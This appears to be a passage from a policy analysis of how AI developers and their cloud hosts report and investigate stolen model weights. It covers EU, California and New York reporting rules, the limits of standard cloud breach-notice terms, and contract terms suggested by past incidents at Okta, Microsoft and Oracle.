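### Reporting stolen weights to a regulator

Three sets of rules deal with what a developer must report after a theft.

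| Rules | When stolen weights count | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | When the theft is a serious security breach | 5 days | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | When the theft results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
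| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much as in California, after amendments | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code is the most useful of the three for an ordinary theft. A developer that has signed it reports to the EU's AI Office, and the reporting period begins once the developer suspects that a theft is reasonably likely to have happened. The developer can file a short first report and add to it later.

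California's rule has a large gap because it doesn't require a developer to report a model's theft as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and run it quietly for years without hurting anyone. California does require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its framework under the law covers how it protects its weights and responds to safety incidents.

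Congress could also override the state rules. Anthropic argued in a policy proposal that Congress should do so only if it enacted a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing.

In all three cases the duty falls on the model's developer. A company that only hosts the weights has no duty under these rules to tell the developer about a break-in. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties for models they develop themselves, but those duties do not cover weights they store for other developers.

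The deadlines also start when the developer learns of the theft or has reason to suspect it. 1Password had good evidence of an intruder, but Okta attributed the activity to malware on a laptop and took 17 days after 1Password's report to find the break-in. In the same position, a developer bound by the European code might have to file its first report on day five, while its host still denied a break-in.

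### Notice in standard cloud contracts

The contracts between the largest developers and their hosts are mostly confidential, but the big providers publish their standard terms for ordinary customers. In their data protection terms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each promise to tell a customer about a security incident without undue delay after becoming aware of it.

This promise has two weaknesses when model weights are stolen. It applies only once the provider becomes aware of a breach, so it would not have helped BeyondTrust during the two weeks when Okta did not believe it had lost anything. It also applies only to the data the terms cover. Amazon's data protection addendum defines customer data as personal data, which does not clearly include model weights. Google's and Microsoft's definitions are broader.

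The standard terms give customers less help with investigating. Customers check a provider's security mainly through reports by outside auditors, who examine whether the provider's controls worked over some past period. These reports do not show who read a particular file on a particular day. Customers need the provider's logs to find that out, and a managed model service may not show developers any logs about their own weights.

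A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars with a host has presumably negotiated better terms than these, but no public information shows whether it has.

### What a developer would need in writing

No customer in the earlier cases is known to have had a contract designed for this problem. The terms below are therefore inferred from what delayed each investigation, and no case shows that they work.

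| What went wrong | Term that might have helped |
|---|---|
| BeyondTrust reported to Okta's support desk on 2 October and, by its own account, met the security team on 11 October | A named security contact who must reply within hours |
| 1Password cleared Okta's engineer using logs that missed the intruders' route to the file | Raw logs of every access to the weights, by any route |
| Okta heard from two customers, neither of whom knew about the other | A duty to say whether other customers have reported similar signs |
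| Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days | Retention for a year or more |
| Oracle denied a breach of "Oracle Cloud" when someone had broken into its older servers | A definition that covers any system that holds the weights or controls access to them |
| Microsoft left a mistaken explanation of the key theft in place for months | A duty to correct earlier statements promptly |

The named contact is probably the cheapest of these and could have saved the most time at Okta. Okta's security team found the stolen account on 16 October, three days after BeyondTrust gave it the intruder's IP address. BeyondTrust had first seen that address on 2 October. If the team had received it that day and the search had taken as long, Okta would have found the account around 5 October.

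That example also suggests that the developer should have to include addresses, times and account names in its first report, even if it is embarrassed about its own security or unsure what they mean. With those details, the host can search for signs of a compromise much more easily than it could with only a suspicion.

The contract could also fix in advance what evidence obliges the host to search its own systems. Otherwise the two companies will argue about it during the incident, when the host has an interest in blaming the developer. Suitable triggers might be:

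- a read of the weights that matches no server the developer started
- the use of a decoy key that the developer stored only with that host
- a sample of the weights that turns up elsewhere and matches the developer's copy.

The last of these should be enough reason for every host to preserve its logs and start investigating, even though it would not prove which host had lost the weights.

Thirty days is clearly too short a time to keep logs. Even a year of logs would often not show how an intruder as stealthy as those in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases got in, so two years would be safer. The cost should be modest if the host keeps only the records that concern one developer's weights, because few people and programs need to read those weights.

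A right to investigate is harder to write because the host's systems hold other customers' data, and no provider would let one customer's staff search them freely. A workable version might let the developer appoint an outside forensic firm that both companies had approved in advance. The firm could see the raw records but report only what concerned the model weights. Okta hired an outside forensic firm, but only after Okta had found the intrusion itself, so the firm could confirm the findings but not help reach them sooner.

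Better terms would not have shortened every delay. A faster way to reach Microsoft would have changed little. Microsoft opened an investigation on the day the State Department called, and still needed ten days because it began with the wrong theory. Keeping logs longer might have helped Microsoft explain how it lost the key.

A contract would also do little against the thief Habryka described, because an executive who ordered a theft could influence the security contact, the logs and any search. To detect such a theft, a developer would need evidence that the host cannot edit, such as hardware proofs of what software each machine is running, checked on computers the host does not own.
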